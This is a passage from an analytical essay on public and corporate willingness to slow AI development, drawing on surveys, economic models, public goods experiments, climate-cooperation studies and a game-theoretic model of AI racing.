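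These sums have to be compared with the cost of the delay. If AI would otherwise have added one percentage point to annual growth, an American on average income would lose about $5,000 a year over the decade. The delay would be well worth it to avoid extinction, roughly break even for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and not be worth it for one that killed a million people. If AI would have raised annual growth to 10%, the average loss would be more than $50,000 a year, which is more than even the $45,000. But people would be much richer by then, so each lost dollar would matter less to them, which is why Jones's limits are so low when γ is 2 or 3.

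Health could matter more than money here as well. Jones did not analyse this delay, but his assumptions can be used to estimate its effect. If AI would again halve the death rate, and future years are not discounted, people who adopt it at once have a 95% chance of living another 200 years on average, so they can expect 190. If they wait ten years, nearly a tenth of them die of ordinary causes first, the rest face a 0.5% risk from AI, and the average is again just under 190. Ten years is then about the longest delay worth accepting. A 50-year delay that made AI equally safe would reduce the average to about 160 years. But if AI did not change the death rate, the ten-year delay would add more than four years to the average life.

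The 80% who supported the delay may therefore have made a good or bad trade, depending on what they expected from AI. Many Australians seem to expect little from it, since the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 64% think its risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Like the Americans who find AI development too fast, these Australians may not see a delay as a sacrifice.

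### Weighing a risk or refusing to run it

The answers to the other question are harder to explain as a calculation, because half of the respondents refused the offer at a 1% risk. A woman with 40 years left to live who accepts at that risk has a 99% chance of living 60 more years, which gives her an average of 59.4. If she cared only about living longer, she should accept any risk up to one in three, and she would also get a solution to climate change.

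They may have been following a rule that nobody should expose the whole of humanity to a risk of catastrophe, whatever the reward. This fits another result Noetel reports, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk equals the combined risk of about 300,000 flights. Someone who sets a limit on acceptable danger, regardless of the reward for exceeding it, would reject the offer without doing any arithmetic. Airline passengers also choose to fly, whereas nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe.

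In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is the same. Many people feel that extinction is worse, perhaps because it would also prevent later generations from being born. Jones recognises that his model leaves this view out, and says it could justify accepting less risk than his limits allow.

Giving more weight to future people doesn't always lead to caution, though. When Jones discounts the future less in his unlimited-wealth case, with γ at 3, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because longer lives add up to vastly more years of life over a long future. Someone who wants humanity to survive, and doesn't care about the total number of years people live, would have no reason to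 accept that risk.

Respondents may also have doubted that AI could solve climate change, or pictured the extra 20 years as years of frailty. Some probably didn't believe the stated risks either. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that in the 2024 edition of the survey, about one in three respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Someone who believes that may think a stated risk of 1% was made up to reassure them.

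A strict rule can't explain all the answers. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of the sample supported the delay without refusing the 1% gamble, since 80% supported the delay and only about half refused the gamble. At least some of these people were presumably weighing risks against benefits. The 50-year result suggests that others were not, or that they saw little to lose, because a majority still supported a delay five times as long, which many of the adults surveyed would not live to see end.

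Researchers could separate the two groups by randomly varying the offer. People who weigh the risk should change their answers if the reward grows from 20 extra years to 50, or if the risk falls from 1% to 0.01%. People who follow a strict rule should keep refusing. The difference would matter in a real campaign over a pause, because news of a cancer cure developed with AI might persuade only the first group to accept the risk.

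## What makes people favour restriction

Jones's calculations describe a person who weighs her own death against her income. Real supporters of a constraint on AI may instead be thinking of their children, the honesty of the companies, or whether some uses of AI are simply wrong. In surveys, people who think AI is dangerous are much more likely than others to want it slowed or banned, but this doesn't prove that fear causes the support. The warnings Americans find most compelling are about jobs and children rather than extinction.

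### Four different reasons

Ruth, the invented bookkeeper who told a pollster that she supported a pause, might have had any of several reasons. She might fear a catastrophe, in which AI kills a great many people or escapes human control. In that case, good evidence that new models were safe would change her mind. If she feared for her job instead, the same evidence would not reassure her, since a safe and reliable model could replace her more easily than an erratic one. She might also fear that her children will prefer a chatbot's company to their friends'. Like the loss of her job, this would harm her own family and could come from a product that works as intended.

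She might also distrust AI companies because she expects them to put profit ahead of safety. In that case she might accept the same AI under independent supervision. Or she might have a moral objection, for example that it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, or to build a mind that can suffer. She would then object even if the machine worked perfectly, the company was honest and nobody she knew lost anything.

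These reasons support different constraints. A pause on training new models would address a fear of catastrophe, but it would not protect Ruth from losing her job to a model already on sale. Independent testing might satisfy her distrust but not her moral objection. Most people probably have several reasons, and one can strengthen another. For example, someone who distrusts the companies has more cause to expect a disaster. Because the reasons overlap in this way, it is hard to work out how much each one contributes to support for restriction.

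### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each. In December 2025, each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in three features:

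- the purpose of the rules, which was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI
- who would write them, either governments or technology firms
- whether they would be national or international

A proposal's purpose mattered most. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it promised safety instead of innovation. Having governments write the rules and making the rules international each added 2.9 points. The effect of safety was similar for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7).

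These figures understate how often people chose safety over innovation. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each country.

| Country | Effect of promising safety | Share choosing safety when the purposes differed |
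|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 points | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 points | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 points | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 points | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 points | 58% |
| India | 3.0 points | 53% |
| China | 1.3 points | 51% |

The effects in India and China are small enough that chance could explain them. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in both countries care more about growth driven by technology. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. The American result fits the polls that asked people to weigh safety rules against faster progress.

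The experiment is weaker evidence that people would accept a slowdown. None of the proposals described what people would have to give up, and rules to strengthen safety might not slow AI development. Promising safety also raised the average rating by only 0.22 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Proposals to promote innovation still scored above the neutral midpoint, so many people seem to want both kinds of rules and to put safety first only when they have to choose.

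About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, a question whose text told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Leaving them out made the preferences slightly stronger, as one would expect if they had been answering more or less at random.

The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as a risk to society, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. It was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three. It differed little between left-wing and right-wing respondents, or between people who knew more about AI and those who knew less.

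The experiment shows that promising safety makes people more likely to choose a proposal. It can't show that fear causes this preference, because it didn't randomly assign fear of AI. Anxious people might both fear AI and like safety rules, in which case reducing their fear of AI might not change which rules they chose.

### Fear, and support for slowing or banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured support for slowing AI separately from support for specific bans. In mid-2023, 1,099 American adults rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The slowing scale combined answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The banning scale covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentience (the capacity to feel) in robots and AIs.

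Respondents supported a ban almost as much as a slowdown (average support was 4.71 and 4.79), perhaps because they didn't have to give up anything in the survey to support either.

The researchers measured fear with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They compared people who were alike in age, sex, income, education, politics and other respects. Their results imply the following differences between people one point apart on each scale.

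| One point more of | Support for slowing | Support for banning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.47 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.13 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.12 | no clear difference |
| Trust in AI systems such as chatbots | −0.17 | −0.16 |

Among Americans surveyed in 2023, perceived risk was by far the best predictor of both kinds of support. Age, voting and other demographic facts, together with familiarity with AI, accounted for only 6% to 8% of the differences between respondents. Adding trust and perceived risk raised this to 46%.

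But the risk scale only partly measures fear of catastrophe. Respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction, which averaged 3.86, just below the midpoint. The statement about harm to people in the United States averaged 4.94, and the one about harm to future generations averaged 5.07. Someone could score high on the scale while thinking mainly of fraud, surveillance or unemployment.

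Agreement bias may also exaggerate the connection. Agreeing was the more alarmed answer to every statement about risk or bans, so people who tend to agree would have scored high on both scales whatever they thought of AI. Respondents averaged 4.90 when asked if they supported government regulation that slows AI and 3.40 when asked if they opposed it. Consistent answers to the second question would have averaged 3.10. The effect on a single question looks small here, but it could add up over several. Bullock and colleagues say that their data couldn't establish what causes what.

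Perceived risk was much more weakly linked to support for regulation in general. In the American survey, it correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for banning it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the seven-country study, the correlation between seeing AI as a risk and agreeing that "AI requires regulation" was 0.11. The surveys used different scales in different countries, which may explain some of the gap. But people can also want rules for something they like, as most drivers want traffic laws. It is harder to see AI as an opportunity and still want it slowed down.

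### Jobs and children

Fear of losing work can change which AI systems people would forbid. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) describes a 2019 conjoint experiment in which 932 people in five countries saw pairs of algorithms and chose one of each pair to prohibit. The algorithms varied at random in seven features, including how likely they were to put respondents and people like them out of work, whether they created new jobs, and how they treated the people whose data they used. The table shows how some of these features changed the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm.

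| Country | High risk to the respondent's job | New jobs created | Data taken without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 points | −13 points | +22 points | +17 points |
| United Kingdom | +11 points | −14 points | +14 points | +10 points |
| Chile | +11 points | −9 points | −3 points | +9 points |
| China | +7 points | −13 points | +9 points | +4 points |
| India | +7 points | −7 points | +8 points | +2 points |

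The figures are rough because there were fewer than 200 people per country on average. The Chilean figure for consent and the Chinese and Indian figures for discrimination are compatible with no effect. The Indian figure for job risk refers to a "somewhat high" risk. Even so, a threat to jobs made prohibition more likely in all five countries. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, so the experiment doesn't measure how many people would want a ban if they could choose not to have one.

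According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko (2024) found in another experiment that presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology.

Warnings about jobs also did best in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times. The aim was to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

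Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk (the danger of human extinction or something comparable) had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction do badly partly because people avoid thinking about death. Their own results give some reason to doubt this, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people on an enormous scale, did better than messages about inequality. They also report great public interest in news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The researchers also suggest that people have trouble engaging with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.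 This may be a better explanation, because everyone knows what a bomb does and many people know someone who has lost a job.

The researchers want to mobilise the public against AI risks, so they had a motive to find a message that works. They had less reason to want the message about extinction to fail, since they write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act themselves.

The result is consistent with the finding that perceived risk is the best predictor of support for slowing AI, because people can be afraid of AI without thinking about extinction. The test compared messages with one another, so it shows that people found other messages more compelling than a warning about extinction, but not whether that warning would have persuaded someone who heard nothing else.

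The study also measured what people said would motivate them, without requiring them to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A warning about jobs could therefore lead someone to take an evening course instead of writing to her senator. If she did write, she might ask for job protection or limits on workplace automation, and have no interest in delaying the training of the next model.

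### Distrust of the companies

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. People who distrust the developers have a reason to favour restricting them even if they think the technology itself could be safe.

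Bullock and colleagues found that among Americans who perceived the same level of risk from AI, those who trusted AI companies less were somewhat more likely to want AI slowed, but no more likely to want bans. Before adjusting for perceived risk, the link between distrust and support for slowing AI was about twice as strong, and distrust also predicted support for bans. The larger estimate is a better measure of the effect of distrust if distrusting the companies makes people think AI is riskier, while the smaller one is better if people distrust the companies because they already think AI is risky. Which came first cannot be determined from a single survey.

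Distrust of companies does not lead people to favour a law if they distrust the government too. The same respondents rated their trust in governments at an average of 3.09 out of 7, and in companies at 3.42. People who were more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI were more willing to slow or ban AI, presumably because they expected the rules to work. Someone who trusts neither may be more like Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI.

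The seven-country experiment also suggests that distrust of companies is not the main reason people want regulation. If it were, respondents should have strongly preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms. The average preference for government rules was 2.9 points. It was strongest in China, at 10.5 points, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. In most of these countries people trusted technology companies more than their own government, and those who trusted the companies most were, if anything, slightly more likely to agree that AI requires regulation.

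Distrust predicts support for a slowdown but not for regulation in general, perhaps because a slowdown demands more of companies. Someone who trusts OpenAI can welcome sensible rules for it and still see no need to slow it down. But the difference between the two studies could also arise because one measured trust in an AI company in 2023 and the other measured trust in technology firms as a whole in 2025.

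### Moral objections

Ehret's experiment is the best of these studies for testing whether people object to AI on moral grounds, because it varied the harm an algorithm did independently of its effect on jobs. In Germany and the United Kingdom, taking data without consent mattered to respondents at least as much as a threat to their own jobs, and discrimination mattered about as much. People also disliked algorithms that nobody could understand, particularly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Chile.

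Ehret then combined the features. In Germany, support for a ban was higher than average for an algorithm that took data without consent, discriminated, weighed people against money and was impossible to understand, even if it created jobs and threatened none. The British result was similar but less certain. For an algorithm with none of these faults, support for a ban was lower than average in Germany and no higher than average in the other countries, even if the algorithm destroyed jobs and created no new ones.

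He concludes that ethical harms vastly outweigh economic benefits. But his comparison changes four ethical features at once and only two economic ones. Taken one at a time, the ethical and economic effects are of similar size in most countries. It is also unclear how much of the ethical effect reflects moral concern. A respondent who forbids an algorithm that takes data without consent may be protecting her own privacy. Objections to discrimination are more clearly moral, since many of those who objected would probably not have been its victims.

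The objections seem to depend less on the field where AI is used. Ehret found no significant difference between fields of use, or between algorithms that made choices about people and those that made choices about things. In the seven-country experiment, safety mattered only slightly more for warfare than for policing or work. However, none of the proposals would have forbidden anything, so none reflected the view that a machine should never choose whom to kill.

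People may also favour restriction because they object to building certain kinds of minds. Of the three bans in the 2023 American survey, the ban on sentient AI had the most support, at 4.82, compared with 4.66 for AI smarter than humans and 4.64 for the largest data centres. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposed moratorium on artificial consciousness helped inspire these questions, worries that conscious machines could suffer. The survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons. They may have shared his concern, but they may also have imagined that a machine with feelings would be angry or ambitious. A follow-up could ask whether people would still ban a sentient AI described as harmless.

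### Arguments that change support

In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested whether arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and private alternatives to government rules change people's support for regulation. They presented the arguments to some people in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024, and measured the effect. All three kinds of argument could affect support in most of the countries, on subjects from privacy and misinformation to security, jobs and discrimination.

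On most subjects, arguments about the costs of regulation lowered support the most. Gallego and Kuo take this as a sign that mentioning costs can reduce people's concern about AI. But support can fall even if concern doesn't. Someone might be exactly as worried as before and conclude that a particular law is too costly. They would still be open to a less costly one, unlike someone who had stopped worrying.

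The finding gives campaigners a reason not to rely on fear alone. Opponents of a slowdown can talk about prices, lost tools and delayed medicines without addressing people's fears. The polls on safety and speed may therefore have measured support before people heard the arguments most likely to reduce it.

Frightening news may not change many people's minds either. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed in 2026 despite the break-ins by AI agents. However, those who already thought so may have become more determined to slow AI development.

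### Is it self-interest?

People may favour restriction purely to protect themselves. Workers want to keep their jobs, parents want to protect their children, and nobody wants to die in a catastrophe. Some of the evidence supports this explanation. In all three fields of the seven-country experiment, people who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly. Prosperous professionals, who may expect to gain from AI, had a weaker preference for it.

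Self-interest should not explain support for restriction among people who fear what AI will do to others but expect no loss themselves. If it were the only motive, they would favour restriction no more than people who don't fear AI at all. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risks to society and about personal effects, but they analysed the answers separately. People who expect AI to harm them usually have reason to think it will harm others too, so the separate analyses can't show which belief leads people to favour restriction.

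Many people do seem to worry more about others than about themselves. Americans in 2023 rated the danger to themselves at 4.39, below the danger to their compatriots (4.94) or to future generations (5.07). But Bullock and colleagues averaged these answers into one measure of risk, so it is unclear whether people supported a slowdown for their own sake or for their descendants'.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that managers, manual workers and people outside the labour force were about equally likely to agree that AI requires regulation, after controlling for age, income and other differences. This is some evidence against the idea that people want rules to save their jobs, although occupation is a poor guide to who will lose work to AI.

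Ehret found that the skills respondents' jobs required made no difference to how they reacted to job losses or new jobs. This is weak evidence against self-interest. Some skills are easier to automate than others, but the experiment told all respondents that people like them would lose their jobs, so a plumber who believed it had as much reason to object as a translator.

Ehret's figures for new jobs are better evidence that respondents cared about more than their own work. The threatened jobs belonged to people like the respondent, while the new ones would go to society as a whole. Someone who cared only about her own work should have reacted much more to the threat than to the promise of new jobs. But the two effects were about the same size in most countries, and in China the promise had the larger effect. Respondents could have hoped to get one of the new jobs, but an uncertain chance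 of a job is worth less than the job they already had.

All else being equal, people over 65 in the seven countries scored 0.6 points higher out of 7 than those under 35 on whether AI requires regulation, even though they would gain little from protecting jobs they have already left and are the most likely to die waiting for a cure that a slowdown delays. They may use AI less and so have less to lose from rules. But in the American message test, people over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to the warnings about jobs and children. Many of them were probably thinking of their own grandchildren. People who aren't parents ranked the messages about children second of the six themes, and concern for family is a less likely explanation for them.

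## Why willingness depends on what others do

Someone who wants AI development to slow down may still refuse to give anything up while everyone else carries on. If the choice were left to Ruth, she might keep her invoicing tool as long as rival firms kept theirs. She might think it unfair that she alone should lose her Thursday evenings, or pointless because one bookkeeper's sacrifice would not make AI any safer. Experiments and climate surveys suggest that both reasons matter, although many people support a costly policy whatever others do.

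### A game in which giving never pays

In one version of the public goods game, the four players start with 20 tokens each instead of $10, and every token given still returns 0.4 tokens to each of them. The table shows how many tokens they end up with if each player gives either everything or nothing.

| Players who give | Each giver ends with | Each player who keeps his tokens ends with |
|---|---|---|
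| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

A player gains 12 tokens by keeping his own, whether or not the others give. If the other three give, he gets 44 instead of 32, and if none of them gives, he gets 20 instead of 8. Someone who cared only about money would therefore keep his tokens whatever the others did. If people give more when others give more, they must have some other motive, such as fairness.

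Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested whether people's contributions depend on what others give. They had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game once, in groups of four, for real money. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. In every group, a random draw then picked one player whose table decided their contribution, while the other three gave amounts they had fixed in advance. A student who overstated their generosity could therefore lose money.

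Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about ten tokens, but gave less and less as the others went beyond that. Even the conditional cooperators were a little selfish, since only four matched the others' average exactly and most of the rest tended to give less.

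Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why giving usually declines when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three players each give 90% of the average amount the others gave in the previous round, and a fourth never gives. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they give 6 in the next round, then 3.6, then about 2.2. Within a few rounds, the three players who were willing to cooperate are giving almost as little as the free rider.

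### When a group must reach a target

In the token game every contribution does some good. Preventing a catastrophe may be different, because a group that does most of what is necessary could still suffer the whole disaster. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game with this feature. Students played in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, they all kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they risked losing everything they had left. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

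Each student's fair share of the target was €20, which left the student with €20 for certain. The table compares this with what a student could expect if nobody gave anything.

| Risk of losing everything if the group missed the target | Average outcome if nobody gave | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10%, the groups had no financial reason to reach the target, so their failure tells us little about cooperation. The result at 90% is more worrying because each student could expect five times as much money if everyone gave a fair share as if everyone gave nothing, and half of the groups still fell slightly short. A student who gave less than a fair share could hope that the others would make up the difference.

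The game shows that a group can fail to protect itself even when its members know the danger is large and have enough money to remove it. It doesn't show that people would ignore a 10% risk of extinction, because the students could lose only pocket money, and avoiding the risk would have cost them half of it.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Those students knew exactly how much they had to raise, but nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it escapes human control. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that this kind of uncertainty can destroy cooperation.

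In one experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and told one another how many chips they would buy, but these pledges were not binding.

When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. When they knew the target but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. In another version, the target was picked at random between 100 and 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Nine of ten groups bought so few that they were certain to lose, and the tenth had a 93% chance of losing. The average group bought 77 chips, about half as many as when the target was known.

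The difference comes from how much one missing chip changes the risk of disaster. Suppose the group needs 150 chips and everyone has promised 15. A student who buys one chip fewer saves €0.95 (the €1 price minus her own €0.05 return) but loses €15, so she keeps her promise. Now suppose the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group is about to buy 200. One chip fewer raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average. She still saves €0.95, so she breaks her promise, and the other nine have the same incentive, even though one missing chip costs the group €2 in total.

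By this reasoning, cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty:

widest range that allows cooperation = €15 / €0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of this limit. When the target was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough to reach it wherever it fell in that range, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of reaching it. When the target was between 140 and 160, no group reached it.

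Uncertainty also made the students' pledges less reliable. When the target was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Students facing the wide range had pledged slightly more on average, partly to encourage the others to contribute, but they most often bought ten chips, the number they could get cheaply. Similarly, AI companies might readily adopt inexpensive precautions but not make the larger sacrifices they promise.

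A law could set a clear limit on AI capabilities, like the thresholds OpenAI has proposed, but companies still wouldn't know where the danger begins. A company that went slightly over the limit could tell itself that it had added little to the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend penalties that don't depend on fear of the disaster. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. An AI agreement might similarly deny advanced chips to developers that refused to join.

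The game is an imperfect comparison for AI because the students' chips added up, so one student could make up for another's stinginess. A single AI developer might cause the catastrophe however cautious the others were. But a developer that knows it is ahead of everyone else has more reason to think its own restraint would make a difference.

### What people will pay when other countries join

Climate policy offers evidence from far more people than these games. The University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey* included interviews with almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. According to Our World in Data, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would. Peter Andre and his three co-authors told Carbon Brief (Evans 2024, *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*) that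 in 110 of the countries, most people believed the willing were a minority. They consider this pessimism an obstacle to climate action, because conditional cooperators give less if they expect little from others.

Part of the gap may not be real, because respondents could say yes without paying anything, and some of them would probably not have paid. According to *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, the second question asked how many of 100 other respondents "are willing to contribute". Some people may have taken this to mean how many would actually pay, in which case 43% could be closer than 69% to the share who would. Telling people about the 69% might then encourage them to give at first but disappoint them later, when they saw what others did.

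#### Participation against price

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) found that wide participation by other countries more than made up for a doubling of a climate agreement's cost. In a conjoint experiment, about 8,500 adults in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between climate agreements. Doubling the cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP, or about $107 a month for an American household, lowered the chance that people chose an agreement by 10 percentage points. Increasing the number of participating countries from 20 to 80 raised that chance by 9 points, and increasing it from 20 to 160 raised it by 15.

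People also cared how the agreement divided the costs. They were 5 to 7 points more likely to choose one that charged countries in proportion to their current emissions than one under which only rich countries paid. They seem to have wanted every country to contribute something. All the respondents lived in rich countries, so they may have wanted to pay less themselves, but they liked charging countries for their past emissions about as much, and that would leave most of the bill with rich countries.

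Companies could sincerely want to slow AI development and still disagree about which rules were fair. If every company had to wait 90 days between models, the leader would stay ahead and its competitors might call the rule unfair. If the rule applied only above a capability threshold, it would bind the leader first and let the others catch up.

#### Fairness or effectiveness?

Bechtel and Scheve found signs of both motives. Increasing participation from 20 countries to 160 raised support by 20 points among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation, and by 9 points among those who did not. The difference suggests a concern with effectiveness, since people who care most about emissions have the most reason to want an agreement that works. Respondents also played a two-person giving game for gift cards. Those who gave more when the other person gave more were almost twice as sensitive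 to the number of participating countries, which suggests a concern with fairness.

Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, tried to separate the motives by experiment. They asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. Support was 53% if their country acted alone and 59% if other major economies also adopted the tax. Some respondents also read that most experts thought the tax would prevent only a few of the harms of climate change, and support among them was almost the same whether or not other countries joined. Others read that it would prevent most of the harms, and support among them still rose from 57% to 62% when other countries joined.

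People probably care what other countries do both because joint action works better and because they want fairness. If effectiveness were their only reason, the promise of a highly effective tax should have removed the difference, but it remained almost as large. But fairness alone cannot explain why the difference disappeared when people expected the tax to achieve little. Perhaps they saw no merit in sharing the cost fairly if the policy would fail.

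Other countries' participation also had a modest effect. Support was only 6 points lower when a country acted alone, and about half of respondents still approved. Bechtel and colleagues acknowledge that some other studies found no meaningful effect. If people think about AI in the same way, many who favour a slowdown would favour it whether or not other countries took part. The Fox News poll about competition with China also suggests this.

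### Can an AI company slow down alone?

AI companies depend on one another more directly than voters do. The employees who petitioned for an international slowdown wrote that no company could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reports. The argument goes as follows:

1. A company that slows down alone loses customers, investors and staff to its competitors.
2. Its competitors carry on, so its sacrifice hardly makes anyone safer.
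3. Each company therefore does better by continuing, whatever the others do.
4. Promises to slow down together would not help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.
5. So only a rule that binds all of them can slow AI development.

The first premise is plausible for long delays but doubtful for short ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training for weeks in 2026 without waiting for others to do the same. A year's delay would be much more dangerous for a company whose competitors are only months behind. Unlike a player who gives away tokens, a company also loses less by holding back if others join in, because it does not fall behind them.

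The second premise is true of a company in third place, but less so of the leader. If the leader is three months ahead and delays its next model by two months, the first model with that capability arrives two months later. If it delays by a year, the first such model arrives only three months later, from a competitor. So a leader can gain some safety by waiting on its own, up to the length of its lead, as long as its competitors don't speed up.

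#### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, challenge the third premise. They model two rival states that can each race to build superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system and both states suffer a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and with no risk. The model counts a safe win as 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat as 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, so a *C* of 4 means it is four times as bad as winning is good.

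Suppose the two states are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Each then has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races against a paused rival has an 82% chance. In that case it can expect

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*)

The table gives a state's average result for three values of *C*, using the formulas in the paper.

| *C* | Rival pauses: pause or race | Rival races: pause or race | Best choice |
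|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 or 0.57 | 0.06 or 0.28 | Race in either case |
| 4 | 0.50 or 0.20 | −0.31 or −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 or −0.53 | −1.04 or −1.08 | Pause in either case |

The third premise holds only in the top row. When *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, a state wants to pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. It behaves like a conditional cooperator, although it does not care about fairness. The fourth premise fails as well, because neither state would gain by breaking a promise that the other was keeping. Each needs a way to check that the other has paused. If one state is far ahead, the model also allows an outcome in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

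This is a good reply to the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but it does not show that states or companies are in the middle row. In the model, a pause removes all of the risk. If a pause only cut the risk from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same advantage as before, equal states would need a *C* of about 6, instead of 1.6, for matching a rival's pause to be worthwhile. The model also has only two players, while at least four American companies are in the race, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a stable pause less likely.

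The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing opinion polls, open letters and international summits. None of these shows how governments would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

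*C* should be high for an executive who would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. But he may believe his own company would build superintelligence more safely than its competitors. If he thinks a rival's victory would be much more dangerous than his own, a greater fear of catastrophe could make him race harder. The model doesn't capture this because it assigns both sides the same risk if they race.

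### Telling a condition from an excuse

A company that says it would slow down if its competitors did may be telling the truth, or it may intend to race whatever they do (the top row of the table). It could say this in either case, and in either case it will keep racing as long as its competitors do, so we can't tell which is true from what it says or how it behaves during a race.

Fischbacher and colleagues solved this problem by making students commit before they knew what the others would do. AI companies could do something similar. If competition law allowed it, a company might sign a contract to stop training models above a certain size for three months. The contract would take effect once named competitors had also signed it and admitted inspectors. A sincere company would have little reason to refuse, apart from disagreements over the terms. A company that was making excuses would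 probably avoid naming a condition, or would add a new one when its competitors met the first. For example, concern about China is a reasonable condition if the company raises it at the start, but more suspicious if the company first mentions it after all its American competitors have agreed to stop.

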